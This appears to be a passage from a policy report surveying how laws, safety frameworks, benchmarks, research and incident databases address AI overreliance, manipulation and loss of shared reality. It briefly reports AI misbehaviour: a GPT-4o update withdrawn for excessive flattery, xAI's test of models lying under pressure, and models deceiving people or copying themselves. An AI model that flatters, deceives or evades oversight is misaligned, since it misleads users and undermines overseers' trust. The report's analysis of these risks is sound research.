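In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. The administration presented this as protecting free speech. The plan is a policy statement, not an executive order, but NIST is a federal agency and began revising the framework. In August 2026 NIST's website still listed the new version as in progress.

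NIST describes the task as covering the 2023 framework and doesn't mention the companion for generative AI, which has the fuller discussion. The list of subjects to remove also doesn't include overreliance or human autonomy, so NIST could follow the instruction exactly and leave its guidance on human-AI configuration unchanged. If NIST applied the same policy to the companion, the passages on information integrity would be harder to keep.

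NIST has published drafts on other subjects. The National Law Review reported a preliminary profile on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025. In July 2026, NIST released draft templates for the documentation that developers publish about their AI systems, which could help users judge what a system is suitable for. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents, which it now calls "SI" systems, for super intelligence. Two of these drafts concern security, which was already the most common subject in federal documents.

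### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some forms of manipulation, and the ban has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

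The ban applies only when all its conditions are met, so it excludes most of the election examples from the first section. A chatbot that gives two neighbours different accounts of a debate, because each seems to like different news, isn't obviously using a manipulative technique. Nobody is deceiving the voter who lets a chatbot choose his candidate at every election. The swindler who imitates a man's daughter is more likely to fall under the ban, but fraud law already covers him.

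The Act also addresses overreliance. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including systems that screen job applicants and systems intended to influence how people vote. Providers must design high-risk systems so that human overseers can stay aware of "automation bias", which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output. These requirements concern people who supervise a system at work. Someone who asks a general chatbot about an illness or a divorce has no overseer, and the chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system.

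To protect shared information, the Act relies mainly on disclosure. Providers must let people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These rules help readers find out where a text or image came from, but they do much less about a true but one-sided answer in a private conversation, because the user already knows that a machine wrote it.

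Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

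This is closest to the Repository's entry on influence at scale (4.1), with some overlap with dangerous capabilities (7.2). The word "strategic" excludes damage that nobody planned. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A developer could use this step to examine loss of consensus reality or widespread dependence, but under the Code the developer decides whether either counts as a systemic risk.

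The Digital Services Act of 2022, which is not specific to AI, is the EU law that comes closest to covering the information ecosystem. It requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess their negative effects on civic discourse and elections and to take steps against them, whether or not anyone intended those effects. A count restricted to AI-specific documents would probably miss this law and could therefore understate the protection that exists.

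### Rules on dependence in China and California

Chinese regulators deal with dependence more directly. Their 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to take effective steps to keep minors from relying too much on the services or becoming addicted to them. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, providers must watch for signs of dependence, intervene in serious cases, and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They also may not design services with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling them psychologically or getting them addicted.

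These provisions treat dependence as a harm even if every answer the service gives is accurate. An inspector can check whether a reminder appears after two hours, but it would be much harder to establish whether a provider had correctly recognised dependence. Monitoring users' emotions also requires the provider to collect very personal data.

China also regulates information, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. The 2023 measures prohibit false and harmful information, but they also require content to uphold "core socialist values", which in practice makes it difficult to separate protecting shared facts from political control. The Chinese standards committee's 2024 safety framework warns that personalised AI services could strengthen "information cocoons", a common Chinese term for filter bubbles. The framework is one of the twelve documents in the Repository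 with an entry on loss of consensus reality.

In the United States, the strongest rules on dependence are state laws, which the figures by Hung and colleagues don't include. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

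Another California law, SB 53, excludes gradual harms through its definition of catastrophic risk. The law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A slow decline in people's judgement or in public knowledge would not qualify, even if it affected millions, because there is no single incident.

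### How the International AI Safety Reports changed

Official scientific reports impose no duties, but governments draw on them when they decide what to regulate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which some 30 countries support. Its first two editions treated autonomy quite differently.

The January 2025 edition grouped risks under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic risks were labour market disruption, unequal access to AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. It had a section on manipulation of public opinion under malicious use and one on bias under malfunctions, but no section on human autonomy.

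The February 2026 edition names only two systemic risks, effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. The autonomy section discusses whether reliance on AI weakens critical thinking, how readily people accept wrong output, and how AI companions affect their users. Bias no longer has its own section, so autonomy gets more prominence than discrimination, which is unusual.

The change is partly one of scope. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, so the removal of the section on bias doesn't mean that bias was considered unimportant. But the same scope could have justified leaving out autonomy, which was absent before, and the 2026 edition added it. Coverage of the information ecosystem grew less. The section on influence and manipulation again falls under malicious use, and neither edition has a section on unintended damage to shared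 knowledge.

### A score for 21 instruments

In a web forum post, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) tried to measure how strongly laws and policies address risks, not only whether they mention them. The post scores 21 instruments on 29 risks. The instruments range from the EU AI Act and NIST's framework to international declarations and company policies. An instrument gets 0 for a risk it doesn't address, 1 for a mention in a preamble or a statement of principles, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement, such as audits or penalties.

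The average score is 0.64 out of 3. Franklin groups the 29 risks into eight areas. "Information and epistemic" risks average 0.62, but "human and societal" risks average only 0.35, the second-lowest score. "Alignment and control" scores highest, at 1.04. Franklin found eleven risks almost entirely uncovered, including "capability atrophy", the loss of skills that people stop using. Only 2% of the combinations of instrument and area score 3, nearly all of them in the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

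The scores are weak evidence. Franklin chose the instruments, partly for their relevance to frontier AI, and reported no second scorer. Anyone can check the published excerpts and reasoning, but the post doesn't show how often another reader would agree. The same average can also describe very different situations. A score of 0.62 across 21 instruments could mean that thirteen mention a risk in passing and eight ignore it, or that four have enforceable rules against it, one mentions it and sixteen ignore it. People might be much better protected in the second case, particularly if one of the four were an EU law that companies follow worldwide.

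The choice of instruments also helps explain why alignment has the highest average in Franklin's table, even though misalignment is among the rarest subjects in the federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied. Franklin included AI developers' safety policies, which have the highest alignment scores, at 2.3 for both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. The same two companies' policies score 0.3 on human and societal risks.

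## Do AI developers and other large companies cover them?

Large companies mention harms to shared information and human autonomy even less often than American federal documents do. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that 6% of the world's 100 largest listed companies publicly acknowledge the risk of overreliance on AI, 4% acknowledge loss of human agency, and none acknowledge loss of consensus reality. By comparison, 41% acknowledge discrimination.

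The leading AI developers also leave most of these harms out of their frontier safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI's had one for persuasion until April 2025. Developers mostly handle these harms through rules for users, written descriptions of how a model should behave, and the test results they publish with new models.

### What 200 companies acknowledge in public

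Saeri and colleagues studied the 100 largest companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 165 terms related to AI and its risks. A language model labelled each matching passage with any of the Repository's 24 risks that the company acknowledged in it, and a person then reviewed the result for every company and risk.

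A company counts as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognises that the risk exists or is relevant, even if it doesn't describe any response. Microsoft meets this standard for overreliance because it warns users of its Copilot assistant that people may accept incorrect or incomplete output.

The labels involve much judgement. When two people labelled the same passages, their choices of risk overlapped by only 48% to 64% on average. The language model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other.

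| Category | Risk taxonomies | 100 largest companies | 13 general-purpose AI developers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of consensus reality (3.2)** | 16% | 0% | 0 |
| **Loss of human agency (5.2)** | 34% | 4% | 2 (15%) |
| **Overreliance (5.1)** | 33% | 6% | 3 (23%) |
| Disinformation at scale (4.1) | 51% | 12% | 6 (46%) |
| False information (3.1) | 37% | 16% | 6 (46%) |
| Unfair discrimination (1.1) | 63% | 41% | 11 (85%) |
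| Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) | 56% | 18% | 6 (46%) |
| Dangerous capabilities (7.2) | 26% | 4% | 4 (31%) |
| Misalignment (7.1) | 49% | 2% | 2 (15%) |

Of the 100 companies, 32 acknowledge no AI risk, which lowers every figure in their column. Among the other 68, 60% name discrimination, close to the 63% of taxonomies that do. But only 9% of the 68 name overreliance, compared with 33% of taxonomies, so a general reluctance to acknowledge AI risks can't explain that gap.

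Companies acknowledge safety risks almost as rarely. Nearly half of the taxonomies include misalignment, but only two of the 100 companies acknowledge it, fewer than acknowledge overreliance. Four companies acknowledge dangerous capabilities, the same number as acknowledge loss of agency. The exception is lack of robustness, which 18 companies acknowledge, perhaps because a company can lose customers or face lawsuits when its AI products fail.

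Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks to the public, and the passages they quote support this. T-Mobile and PepsiCo warn that hackers will use AI against them, and Disney worries about copyright. The Brazilian mining company Vale, which is outside the top 100, does mention disinformation, but its concern is that fakes could turn public opinion against Vale. Annual reports, which make up 41% of the documents, exist largely to tell investors what might cost the company money, and the loss of a common picture of reality would not obviously cost any one company money.

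The zero for consensus reality also depends on the definition. Saeri and colleagues used the Repository's short definition, but the longer one includes general distrust. IBM, one of the 100 companies, warned that deepfakes "could erode the public's trust in what they see and hear". The study quotes this under disinformation, but a coder using the longer definition might have counted IBM under both headings.

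The 13 companies that build general-purpose AI models acknowledge an average of eight risks, compared with three for the top 100 companies as a whole. Eleven of the 13 acknowledge discrimination, but only three acknowledge overreliance. None mention loss of consensus reality, although AI risk experts in a companion survey rated such developers' responsibility for it at 4.7 out of 5, the same as for robustness.

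These 13 companies only partly match what most people would consider the leading AI developers. They include the chipmaker AMD and the phone operator China Mobile, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, which were not listed on a stock exchange. Saeri and colleagues also excluded model cards, the documents that developers publish about individual models. OpenAI and Anthropic discuss several of these harms at length, often in such documents, so the study probably understates how much the leading developers acknowledge them.

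### How a capability threshold works

A developer's frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a certain level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. It starts with a way AI could cause severe harm, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and describes what a model would need to be able to do to cause it. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

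OpenAI tests new frontier models for these abilities before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. For cybersecurity, OpenAI has promised to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified those safeguards.

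Companies do come close to these levels. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

OpenAI tracks a capability in this way only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
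- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Loss of consensus reality would probably not meet most of these criteria. It develops slowly, societies disagreed about basic facts long before 2021, and there is no accepted test for it. It could still be impossible to remedy, since people who trusted none of the same sources would find it hard to agree on a solution. Overreliance is easier to measure, but it also builds up gradually, and many of its effects on each person are small.

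### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, a beta from December 2023, covered persuasion as well as cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In August 2024, OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, because of a borderline result, and "low" for the other three categories. Models with a medium rating could still be released.

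In the revision of 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It also left persuasion off a new list of "research categories", capabilities it is still studying, such as a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only harms that meet its definition of severe, and that persuasion does not fit the criteria. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI would instead rely on its rules against political manipulation, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for standards that record where images and videos came from.

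OpenAI didn't specify which of the five criteria persuasion fails, but severity is the most likely. A propaganda campaign that swung a national election could do great damage without killing anyone or causing a measurable economic loss. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or handle it through its other safeguards.

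Part of the risk remains in the framework under another name, "long-range autonomy". This research category includes models that deceive people to carry out something like a cyberattack. It covers persuasion used to cause another severe harm, but not the effects of persuasion on public debate.

OpenAI returned to manipulation a year later, in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation among its key risks, along with the other three that the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess, so the Code is probably why manipulation is included. OpenAI still describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

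### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". It covers models with powerful manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

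The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps this threshold but labels it "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. To reach it, a model must also be capable enough that additional harm on a severe scale can reasonably be expected, compared with a world without generative AI.

Google's manipulation threshold is narrower than its name suggests. Google classes manipulation as misuse, which requires someone with harmful intentions, so the threshold leaves out harm that nobody planned. The EU Code's definition leaves it out too.

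In the same update, Google introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It set them for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation, although it may add more later. A model moderately good at changing people's minds would therefore not trigger any safeguards under the framework.

If a model reached the manipulation threshold, Google would have to develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body would then have to approve the model before release. Google recommends the same protection against model theft for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks. It argues against more expensive security, saying that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself.

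Google DeepMind has also developed a way to test for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2026). Researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign them to an AI model or to a comparison without AI, and then record their attitudes and behaviour again. Only some of the models are explicitly instructed to steer the participants. The researchers measure how far people change (efficacy) and how readily the model tries to manipulate them (propensity).

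### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but made no commitment on them because it thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. Google DeepMind's experiments make this reason weaker than it was in 2024. The February 2026 version of the policy still concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research.

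Meta's framework of February 2025 covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks both exclude slow or diffuse harms, which is unsurprising because OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's.

The framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025 covers malicious use and loss of control. It includes an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states to be true. xAI uses this test to judge whether people could lose control of a model, rather than to protect public knowledge. The company committed to releasing only models that lie in fewer than half of the test cases, which is a lenient limit for a system that people consult for facts.

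| Developer | Version compared | Threshold for persuasion or manipulation | Signed the safety chapter of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Removed in 2025 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Yes, exploratory | Yes |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | No | Yes |
| Meta | February 2025 | No | No |
| xAI | August 2025 | No | Yes |

None of these five frameworks has a threshold for loss of consensus reality, overreliance or loss of human agency. The EU Code commits four of the five developers to assess the risk of manipulation whether or not their own frameworks include it, so it has more influence on this risk than the last two columns might suggest.

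### Rules for users and for models

Developers' usage policies restrict what customers may do with a model. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and Anthropic prohibits deceptive election material and the targeting of voters. In October 2025 OpenAI also banned customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and medicine without human review, which addresses one form of lost agency. But usage policies can only address harms that come from breaking a rule, which excludes harms such as a user gradually ceasing to think for himself.

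Behaviour specifications apply to the model instead, so they can cover harms that nobody intends. OpenAI's *Model Spec* instructs its models not to flatter users or pursue an agenda of their own. In October 2025, OpenAI added instructions to respect users' ties to other people and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models covers the information ecosystem more directly than any of the five safety frameworks do. It says Claude should encourage independent thinking and be cautious about promoting its own views, because a model that talks to millions of people could make their opinions more alike. The constitution's short list of absolute prohibitions includes matters such as weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure, but not manipulation or dependence, so Claude has to weigh those two against other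 considerations.

A developer's models may not behave as its specification says they should. Some evidence of how they do behave is in system cards, which developers publish with new models. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the most recent GPT-4o. It didn't give the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy was with either model.

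OpenAI has published more about emotional reliance. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this would be at least 1.2 million people. In a set of deliberately difficult test conversations, an updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote that standard, and another developer might draw the line between warmth and unhealthy attachment elsewhere. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

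### What difference a threshold makes

A developer that sets a threshold commits in advance to what it will do about a particular result. OpenAI has made no such commitment for its figures on emotional reliance. If its next model met the standard only 80% of the time, OpenAI could delay it, release it with a warning, or change the test without breaking a published promise.

Ten days after revising its framework, OpenAI had trouble with a harm the framework did not track. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so flattering that the company began to withdraw it within three days. OpenAI later admitted that its release process had no tests for sycophancy, and that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The old persuasion category would probably not have caught the problem, because its tests measured whether AI-written arguments changed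 people's opinions. OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as possible reasons to block a release. A company can therefore block a release without a threshold, but outsiders then have no fixed standard for judging whether it should have done so.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish on catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not similarly require them to meet a target for sycophancy.

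Thresholds are less firm than they may appear. *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without them, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on a web forum, argues that the document is a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

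A threshold in a safety framework has no effect until a model reaches it, while a usage policy or specification applies from the day of release. Moving manipulation from a usage policy to a safety framework could leave people less protected if the developer stopped enforcing its rules against ordinary manipulation campaigns. The two work better together. Google, for example, presents its framework as an addition to its other policies.

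Capability thresholds are especially poorly suited to overreliance. A friendlier voice or a longer memory of past conversations could make users more dependent on a chatbot without making the model more capable, so a capability test would not detect the change. A useful threshold would have to be based on how people use the product. It could use, for example, OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show signs of emotional attachment.

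## Are these harms tested for and recorded when they happen?

Developers and researchers rarely test AI systems for overreliance, loss of agency or loss of consensus reality. They test far more often for false statements, bias and toxic content, which a tester can find in a single answer. Incident records are similarly uneven. Of the 988 incidents that the AI Incident Database lists under the Repository's categories, 115 concern unfair discrimination and at most four concern loss of consensus reality.

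### What the tests cover

In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues tried to collect every safety evaluation applied to generative AI. They found 83 evaluations of how models represent different groups of people, but very few of harms to human autonomy. According to Google DeepMind (2023), 85.6% of the evaluations tested a model's capabilities in isolation, 9.1% studied people using a system, and 5.3% studied effects on society or other large systems.

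*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to December 2023 and reviewed more than 200 evaluations. Ninety-five of them dealt with representation and toxicity, and again few tested for harms to autonomy.

Later studies have looked at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort all 194,955 questions in six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to consider. One question could count under several headings.

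| What the questions test | Questions | Average share of each benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (presenting falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Misalignment with human intent or values | 813 | 0.2% |
| **Manipulation, persuasion and deception** | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
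| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |

The Code's list has no heading for overreliance, loss of agency or loss of consensus reality, so the study couldn't count questions about them. It shows that these benchmarks cover some of the most serious safety risks even less than they cover manipulation. But developers test for cyberattacks and weapons in other ways, and Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out specialised and often confidential evaluations.

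One benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96% of the bias questions. It uses ambiguous situations to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Without it, at most about 2,000 of the remaining 136,000 questions would concern bias. A single large benchmark for overreliance could change the distribution of questions just as much.

Prandi and colleagues also report that 88.2% of the questions cover "harmful manipulation", one of the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess. This figure combines the questions on hallucination, bias, misalignment, manipulation and the handling of images or sound, because they reason that each could contribute to manipulation. An ordinary exam question can therefore count as a test for manipulation, since a wrong answer is a false statement. Only 0.3% of the questions concern manipulation directly. More than a third of those come from MMLU, a collection of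 academic and professional exam questions, which can test whether a model answers questions about persuasion correctly but not whether it would manipulate anyone.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes software that runs 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and groups the results under the Code's four risks. The developers picked the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence for each risk. Manipulation is one of the four and has its own set of tests, but overreliance and loss of consensus reality have none because the Code's list doesn't include them.

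### What researchers study

Research papers show a similar imbalance. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. From 2022 to 2025, they found two papers on addiction to AI and none on deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop practising. False information and discrimination were the most common safety topics.

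The true number is probably higher. The published search terms include "over-reliance" with a hyphen, so the search may have missed papers that spell it as one word. The search also left out CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, where researchers often publish studies of how people use AI. But even ten times as many papers would make up only about 5% of the year's safety research.

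Chalkidis and Søgaard also searched the documents that developers published with seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and found little about deskilling or addiction. Their most recent OpenAI document was the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, so their review doesn't cover OpenAI's October 2025 promise to test routinely for emotional reliance.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five AI companies and six American universities. It divides credit for each paper according to where its authors worked.

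| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

None of the papers in the behaviour category covered addiction or people forming relationships with AI. The category includes persuasion and flattery, but also reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its training goal. Reward hacking is mainly a safety topic, so the category's size may overstate how much research concerns effects on users.

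Strauss and colleagues attribute such gaps to companies' commercial interests and to an influential tradition of research on existential risk. Their figures fit the commercial explanation better for misinformation than for effects on behaviour. Misinformation makes up about three times as large a share of university research as of company research. The shares for effects on behaviour are nearly equal, even though university researchers have no product to protect. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that academics tend to follow the companies' choice of topics, which could explain the similar shares, but so could the difficulty of the research.

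Safety research has also moved towards attacking and restricting models. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together made up 18% of safety papers in 2020 and 60% in 2025. The 2020 figure seems to rest on only a few dozen papers, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Much of this work concerns people who try to misuse a model or break its safeguards, but people can gradually become dependent on a chatbot through normal use.

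### Why standard tests miss these harms

Most safety tests score one answer at a time. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) gives the example of a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes the usual safety tests, but over time the companion shapes how the student makes decisions, and the student comes to depend on it emotionally. Some tests run over several turns of conversation, but these often assume that the user is trying to make the model misbehave.

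Common scoring methods are also a poor fit for these harms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. A common measure is how often the model refuses harmful requests. This works for requests such as instructions for building a weapon, but not for harms such as dependence on a chatbot, which users don't ask for.

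Testers can detect some harms only by comparing many users. In the earlier election example, the chatbot's differing answers to the two neighbours could both pass an accuracy test. A tester would have to compare the answers, then find out whether the neighbours' beliefs had diverged and whether the chatbot was the cause. A benchmark doesn't include people whose beliefs can be measured, so it can cover at most the first step.

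In other cases the harm is a change in the user. The same essay may save an experienced writer an hour but keep a student from learning to write. A benchmark that scores only the essay gives both cases the same result.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. The gap can grow because mistakes are rare. If a chatbot gets one answer in 100 wrong, a user has about a 60% chance of seeing no mistake in the first 50 answers. Many users could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time, and they may stop checking before the first serious error.

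Kasneci and Kasneci argue that such failures go unnoticed because they look like normal operation, arise from several parts of an organisation or system together, build up over time, and weaken people's ability to catch errors. The last reason is the most important for monitoring, because overreliant users are poorly placed to report their own overreliance. The paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common these failures are. Its argument is a reason to measure overreliance, but it isn't evidence that overreliance exists or is widespread.

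Developers also have practical reasons for testing some harms more than others. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, and interviewed ten people from model developers. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, was the most consistently reported subject. One interviewee said companies focus on toxicity because they worry about their reputations, and another said some other impacts were too nebulous to measure easily. A third said evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or are required by regulation.

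Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on bias had declined, and one developer said the company was playing down the subject because of the political climate. The study leaves out effects on public trust because these depend on how people use a model after release. That limit is sensible for a study of models, but it means that even a broad audit of social impacts doesn't cover the information ecosystem.

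Existing tests also influence new ones. Rauh and colleagues report that researchers built Winogender and WinoBias to study how language models work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later reused them as general tests of bias, and the same narrow focus on gender and occupation then spread to tests of image generators. Researchers testing for bias could therefore start from existing, if imperfect, questions, while those testing for emotional dependence on chatbots had no comparable set to copy.

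### Tests designed to detect dependence

Some researchers now look for dependence in real conversations. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed chats that users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika had donated for research. They excluded purely fictional role-play, which left 114 conversations from 110 adults.

They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or reduces the user's autonomy, and they list 14 behaviours that may indicate it. Examples of overreliance include finding it hard to stop using the AI and leaving important judgements to it. They record harm separately from these behaviours so they can check how often the two occur together, instead of assuming that strong attachment is harmful.

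At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Harm was visible in 12 of the 114 conversations (10.5%). No single behaviour reliably indicated harm. Their combination with each other and with circumstances such as distress or a lack of other support mattered more. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend that companies respond to recurring patterns rather than isolated messages.

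One relevant message was enough for a conversation to count toward the 63.2% figure, so it doesn't mean that most users of companion services are overreliant. The participants were also volunteers, and people with very private or troubling conversations may have been less willing to share them. The data don't show much about slow change, because half of the users whose chats had usable dates had a history of no more than a few hours. The harm figure could also be too low, since a user who has stopped seeing friends might never mention it to the chatbot.

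Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find these behaviours automatically. Freely available models detected 12 of the 14 satisfactorily, each in at least one set-up. The result is promising but somewhat overstates the models' performance, because it uses the best set-up for each behaviour and some behaviours occurred in only a few users. If the method works elsewhere, a company could use it to monitor dependence across millions of conversations, but this would mean analysing some of its users' most private messages.

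Other methods measure the user directly. Nguyen and colleagues describe the LLM-D12 scale, which separates dependence on AI for tasks from emotional dependence. An organisation could also run a reliance drill to test whether people notice mistakes in AI advice. Researchers can also follow people over time. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tracked emotional dependence in nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks.

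All these methods study individuals or their conversations, so none measures loss of consensus reality. Weidinger and colleagues suggested in 2023 studying political polarisation and trust in the media to assess AI's effects on society. Such research can show that people's views have moved apart, but many other things affect politics and the media, so it is hard to tell how much of a change is due to AI and harder to attribute it to a particular model. Developers also can't run this kind of study in the weeks before a release.

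### What incident records contain

Incident databases could make up for gaps in testing, because they record harms after release even if no one had a test for them. Software sorts incidents in the AI Incident Database into the Repository's domains. The site gives totals for the five most common domains, and the last row of the table counts the remaining incidents.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
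| Malicious actors and misuse (4) | 283 | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations (7) | 261 | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxicity (1) | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation (3) | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security (2) | 76 | 8% |
| **Human-computer interaction (5)** and socioeconomic and environmental harms (6) together | 40 | 4% |

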